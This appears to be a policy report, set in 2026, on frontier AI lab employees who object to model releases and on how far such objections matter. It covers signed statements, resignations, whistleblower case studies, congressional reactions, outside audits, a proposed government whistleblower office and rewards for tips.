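An unofficial first-day copy of the statement, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

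thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a count from the first evening, which compares the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These figures are not a poll. Many people may not have heard about the statement by that evening, and someone who had might have stayed off the list because it went too far or not far enough.

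Signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would voluntarily design the mechanisms before the government stepped in.

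Critics attacked the statement from several sides. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop." The prisoner's dilemma partly answers this, because a company that stopped alone might lose its place to a competitor. It is a weaker excuse for not taking smaller steps, such as testing a model for another month. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signatories had asked for an international effort partly for that reason, though that doesn't mean China would join.

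Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too mild. He objected that it opened by calling a good future with AI "not guaranteed", when some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation above 90%. He compared this to engineers promoting a bridge's benefits for commuters while arguing about whether it will collapse. thezvi agreed that the wording was soft but thought a blunter text would have attracted far fewer signatures.

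An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed. Her signature may show that she holds the view, or at least doesn't mind people thinking so, but not that she would oppose her employer over a release or that the employer would tolerate it if she did. Management could easily endorse the statement because it asked the government to act and didn't require any company to change its launch schedule.

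The signatures from Meta are more informative in this respect, because its employees were signing something their chief executive seemed to dislike. The first day's list included 62 Meta employees. On the same day, according to The Next Web, Mark Zuckerberg told the *New York Times* that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta had also just signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

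Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 people, kept their names off the public list. Some may have signed before they knew their employer would endorse the text, and others may have feared abuse from strangers or trouble with a future employer. Whatever their reasons, many people didn't feel safe publicly signing even a cautious request that two of the largest companies supported.

### The February 2026 resignations

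Employees who think their company is going wrong can also leave. Two researchers did so publicly in the same week of February 2026, though neither was trying to stop the release of a particular model.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay summarised in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and that a company selling advertising based on those conversations would have reasons to influence users in ways nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News' request for comment, but had said earlier that it was looking for sustainable ways to earn money.

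Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, was much less specific. In his departure letter, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" and that the world was in peril from AI and other crises.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter and joked that Sharma's shares might have just vested. There was no evidence for that, but his vagueness made the joke easy. Sharma named no decision in which Anthropic had set its values aside, so readers could not check his claim and the company had nothing specific to answer. Hitzig's readers could at least judge her argument about advertising without knowing her motives.

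### Whether to stay

On 8 October 2026 Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of getting the next model ready to ship. He rejected the claim that one company or country had to win because the others would be worse. He thought none of them was prepared to safely build the AI they were racing to develop, which would mean that the payoff table's prize for releasing first is not real.

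Bengio later went further, telling CBS News in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that even people who work on safety inside the companies are "in some ways" contributing to the danger. A safety team that fixes a model's worst faults may make executives more comfortable releasing it and starting on a stronger one.

But Bengio accepted that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and told readers that it needed people like them. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and LawZero gives people who leave somewhere to continue their research.

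Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about careers and global problems, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* for objecting from inside, though he also thinks staff should sometimes quit and speak out. He argues that many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear their staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. An employee can use that fear as long as she might leave. Once she has left, she can speak more freely, but she can no longer threaten to leave and no longer sees the test results.

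Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and kept his job at Anthropic, which shows how much an employee can say. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed there, wrote that Hubinger meant it and had worked on the problem since long before there was money in it.

In a follow-up quoted by Financial Express, Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's risk report had concluded, and that he was worried about future superintelligence. His posts are good evidence that Anthropic tolerates alarming statements about where AI is heading, but because he wasn't opposing a release, they don't show how it would treat an employee who said publicly that next month's model was unsafe.

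Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before he wrote this, to join the outside evaluator METR. He described former colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He saw outside evaluation as a way to keep working on the problem without helping to build the models. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on Google DeepMind's safety team, also left in September. Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits* reports that he called on companies to coordinate and end their "manic race".

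Hubinger, Coxon and Chughtai all signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and by mid-September only Hubinger still worked for a frontier company. Their choices depended on more than how dangerous they thought AI was. Someone deciding whether to stay also has to judge who would replace her and whether managers ever change a decision because of what she says. The company loses little safety if her replacement is just as careful, but a less careful one could make the next release more dangerous, and many such departures would leave the company with the people least inclined to object.

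## Does speaking up change what companies release?

Companies seldom explain what changed their minds about a release. Most of the evidence on whether employees' objections make a difference therefore comes from collections of well-known cases and from the order of events.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) maintains the main collection of AI cases, *AI and tech whistleblowers stories*, last updated in March 2026. AIWI found more than 70 cases and has published 22, six about named people and 16 about anonymous ones. Three of the named cases involve Timnit Gebru, Shane Jones, and Daniel Kokotajlo together with the other signatories of the Right to Warn letter. The other three are older or come from outside AI laboratories. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm from the company's products, Jack Poulson resigned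 from Google over a censored search engine it was building for China, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.

When AIWI announced the collection, it said that the named objectors had tried internal channels first and that some change at the company had followed every time. The case pages support only weaker versions of both claims. They list Haugen and Kokotajlo as having gone only outside their companies, so four of the six tried internal channels first. AIWI also counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact on the company. Anyone well known enough to be in the collection has brought their employer some scrutiny, so a figure of 100% was almost guaranteed. AIWI says it is uncertain how effective the changes were. It asked the whistleblowers, but not their employers, to review the cases.

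Even with a stricter definition of success, public cases can't show how often objecting works. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 employees object internally to a release. Managers quietly fix the problem for 30 of them. Another 65 fail to change anything and give up. The last five go to a newspaper, and all five bring their employers scrutiny, but only one gets a product changed. A collection of public cases would include only those five. Its success rate would be 100% if scrutiny counted as success and 20% if only changed products did, whereas 31% of all 100 objections changed something.

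Only the companies could supply the missing cases. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, an appeal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that no major AI company published data on the outcomes of its internal reports.

### Thirty whistleblowers from 15 industries

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from outside AI, dating from 1978 to 2020. They were drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. For each case, Beri usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, and how and why the person reported it. He left a field blank if the sources didn't settle it, so many of the results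 are ranges.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third seemed to have a grudge. Money was a factor in 27% of the cases, although only four whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, including 20% to 30% who unjustly lost their jobs, and four received death threats. Reporting hurt the careers of about half and helped the careers of at least 17%. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it.

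Everyone in the sample had reported successfully, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, so this study can't give a success rate either. The choice of famous cases also affects the other figures. Dismissals are more newsworthy than a manager's thanks, so retaliation may be less common among ordinary whistleblowers, while anonymity is probably more common. AIWI's collection has 16 anonymous cases out of 22, all of which reached the public through journalists.

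The finding on motives probably applies best to AI, since researchers such as Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon put a lot of money at risk by leaving. Other findings apply less well. The most common wrongdoing in the sample was fraud and safety violations, which an authority can usually punish, but a dangerous AI release may be legal. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years, so someone who took months to decide whether to report it could still help to end it. An engineer who objects to publishing a model's weights may have only days to decide whether to speak up.

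### What followed the known objections

An objection can stop or alter a release, change a company's policy, lead to a law, or attract public attention. The table sorts the best-known cases by these four effects and rates the evidence that the objection was the cause. "Strong" means the company or lawmaker soon acted on the specific complaint or gave it as a reason for acting. "Moderate" means the timing fits, but other people or pressures were pushing for the same result. "Weak" means the change was already under way or has another good explanation.

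| Effect | Objection | What followed | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Shane Jones on Copilot Designer | Microsoft blocked several prompts but kept the product available | Strong, for those prompts |
| Release | Jack Poulson on Google's Chinese search engine | Google ended the project | Moderate: other employees protested too |
| Release | OpenAI staff on ChatGPT's "adult mode" | OpenAI shelved it | Moderate: investors also objected |
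| Release | Lukasz Krupski on Tesla's Autopilot | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles | Weak: regulators were already investigating crashes |
| Release | Anonymous employees on unreleased models, November 2026 | Anthropic paused new frontier releases | Weak |
| Release | Anonymous testers on the hurried testing of o3 | OpenAI released o3 five days later | No visible effect |
| Policy | Daniel Kokotajlo and others on OpenAI's exit agreements | OpenAI dropped the terms | Strong |
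| Policy | Anonymous Meta employee on chatbot rules for children | Meta revised the rules | Strong |
| Policy | Timnit Gebru on Google's research review | Google reorganised its AI ethics work | Moderate for the reorganisation, weak for any improvement |
| Law | Kokotajlo and others on exit agreements | Senators proposed a federal whistleblower bill | Strong, for the proposal |
| Law | Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter | California passed SB 53 | Moderate |
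| Law | Frances Haugen on Facebook | The EU and the UK passed online safety laws | Weak that she prompted them |
| Attention | Jacob Coxon's resignation | Dozens of members of Congress called for action | Strong |
| Attention | Anonymous employees, November 2026 | Senators called for new restrictions | Strong |

The evidence is strongest for narrow complaints that the company could easily resolve. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* reports that in August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to talk to children in "romantic or sensual" ways. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. OpenAI's exit agreements were also easy to fix, because dropping a clause did not delay a product.

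AIWI sometimes overstates whistleblowers' influence on laws. It credits Haugen with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, but the European Commission proposed the EU act in December 2020 and the British government published a draft of the UK act in May 2021, months before she went public. She may still have influenced the final texts. AIWI is more careful in one place about Kokotajlo, saying the direct link between his case and later legislation is unknown. There is better evidence of a link for the federal bill, because Senator Chuck Grassley's office cited AI companies' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for it in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

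Anthropic's pause is the most important case for release decisions and one of the hardest to interpret. Six days after Axios reported the employees' fears, the company announced the pause and a delay in training its next model. But Mills's original Axios article already included an Anthropic spokesperson's comment that the company had delayed training a recent model for security. If that was the same delay, the article can't have caused it. The pause in releases might have been a response to the article, or the employees' arguments inside the company might have led to both the pause and the leak.

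OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, and no employee is known to have gone public beforehand. Staff ran those tests, and some may have argued hard for cancelling. If so, their success would not appear in any collection of whistleblower cases.

### How lawmakers responded in September and November 2026

Within three days of Coxon's resignation post of 8 September, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, the reaction was broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from AI company staff and included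 lawmakers who rarely took part in AI debates.

Most of the legislation they discussed was older than the post. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the main bills. Members had introduced the FRONTIER Act and a bill requiring a "kill switch" in July, and on 3 September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence. July's Hugging Face break-in had already given lawmakers a reason to act. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats wrote to the two companies in August about such incidents and called for hearings. Coxon probably made existing proposals more urgent, but there is little sign that he prompted new ones.

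Senate negotiators were also discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the secretary could also send government auditors to test models. Reuters could not find out which steps would count as reasonable.

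None of this quickly became law. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that the government already had the powers it needed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess. Some Democrats were sceptical too, and one senior member told Solender, "I think he's wrong", adding that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Members still kept introducing bills. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes one from Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim.

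The anonymous employees' warnings in November brought a similar reaction. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quotes four senators who called for immediate action. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, while Sanders wanted a pause in advanced AI development. Schatz objected to delaying action until the next year.

By then the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, though they would not take control until January. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. That is another good explanation for lawmakers' interest. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. But a select committee was in doubt, because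 some incoming committee leaders wanted to protect their own authority over AI.

### Side effects inside the companies

A disclosure can make it harder for the next person to object. After a leak, a company has a reason to let fewer people see its test results, which leaves fewer people able to notice when a report to executives omits a result. Companies also restrict information to keep it from competitors and foreign spies, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy they would have imposed anyway.

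Staff may also write less down. An engineer may prefer to raise her doubts in person if she knows that a newspaper might print her messages or that her employer can search them, as OpenAI reportedly has done to trace leaks. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens at AI companies. If it is common, it harms the most careful objectors, because an engineer who warned her managers only in conversation can't later prove it. Outside investigators would also have fewer records to examine.

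Companies sometimes break up the team an objector belonged to. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives gradually lose interest in a safety or ethics team, some members speak out, and the company disbands the team, saying its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer found similar cases at Meta and Google as well as OpenAI. AIWI records that OpenAI dissolved its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the second dedicated safety team it had closed in under two years. That doesn't show that OpenAI was punishing dissent, and a company can have good reasons to spread safety staff across its product teams. But an employee may worry that speaking out will put her own job at risk and lead the company to disband her colleagues' team.

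When someone resigns publicly, the company also loses an employee who was willing to object. Coxon, who according to Solender gave up his equity after four months at Anthropic, can't object to the company's next model from inside. The loss is smaller if people like him move to outside evaluators, as Joe Benton did, and if those evaluators have access to the models.

### Outside auditors

Several proposals would make release decisions depend less on one employee's courage to object. The most popular is to have outsiders check the companies. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that in November Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to embed outside evaluators, and that it let the government halt work on a model too powerful to contain easily. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess developers. On 9 September, California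 enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

Auditors could help an engineer who finds that a report to executives omits a dangerous test result. They might find the omission themselves, and she could tell them about it as part of her job, without going to a regulator or a newspaper. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees do better work when they expect an audit.

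Homewood and colleagues discuss several objections to outside reviews. An auditor can leak a company's secrets, and the paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open, and showing them the most sensitive documents only in a secure room. Reviews take staff time and money, and small developers find them harder to afford. A careless review can also give false reassurance.

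Homewood and colleagues' proposal has two further limits for someone who objects to a particular release. First, it covers only whether a company follows its own safety framework, so it would not help an engineer who thinks the framework is too weak. A separate review would have to judge that. Second, Homewood and colleagues suggest annual reviews as the standard for more ambitious companies, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A review could affect a launch only if the company had to complete it beforehand and delay the model after a failed review.

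Auditors also need some courage to speak up if the company chooses and pays them, because it can hire someone else next time. LawAI points out that California's SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. A regulator could reduce the pressure on auditors by assigning them to companies and collecting their fees from those companies.

### A government whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate reports from across the AI industry. Employees could report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website. The office would also advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, which would be useful because the field's rules are new and often vague.

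Companies might prefer such an office to the alternatives, such as leaks to newspapers. In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI argued that a designated hotline or office would handle trade secrets securely and make them less likely to reach competitors.

The office would need enough skilled people to tell a serious warning from a mistaken one. The SEC, which runs the best-known American whistleblower programme, received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift such tips, which would mean at least 500 tips per employee. An AI office would get fewer tips, but each might need a reader who understands a biology test or a model's logs, and AI companies pay people with those skills far more than governments do.

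The office would also need the power to act on reports. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that an agency with this power is as important as protection for whistleblowers. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. An office that could only file the engineer's warning while the company launched the model would confirm that doubt, and her colleagues would be less likely to report the next problem.

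### Paying for tips

The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from their tip. Supporters of such rewards can cite Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which reports that whistleblowers' tips led to about 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, nearly $53 billion. Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive a similar share or more, because they may give up unusually well-paid careers.

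One objection is that rewards encourage false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if the office rejects them, which again depends on its staff. Another objection is that payment may weaken people's moral motives. Experiments on this have given conflicting results, and Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks.

A more serious difficulty for AI is that rewards are paid out of penalties. Sayidali and colleagues note that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal, and a lawful release produces no penalty to share. Even when there is a violation, the reward may be too small. The maximum penalty for violating SB 53 is $1 million, so a reward on the SEC's terms would be at most $300,000, well below the median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer. Larger penalties would solve that problem, but an employee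 who expects a share might then wait for a small violation to become a large one before reporting it. Congress could avoid this by paying a fixed sum for an early warning that prevents harm, though someone would have to decide whether the harm would have happened without the warning.
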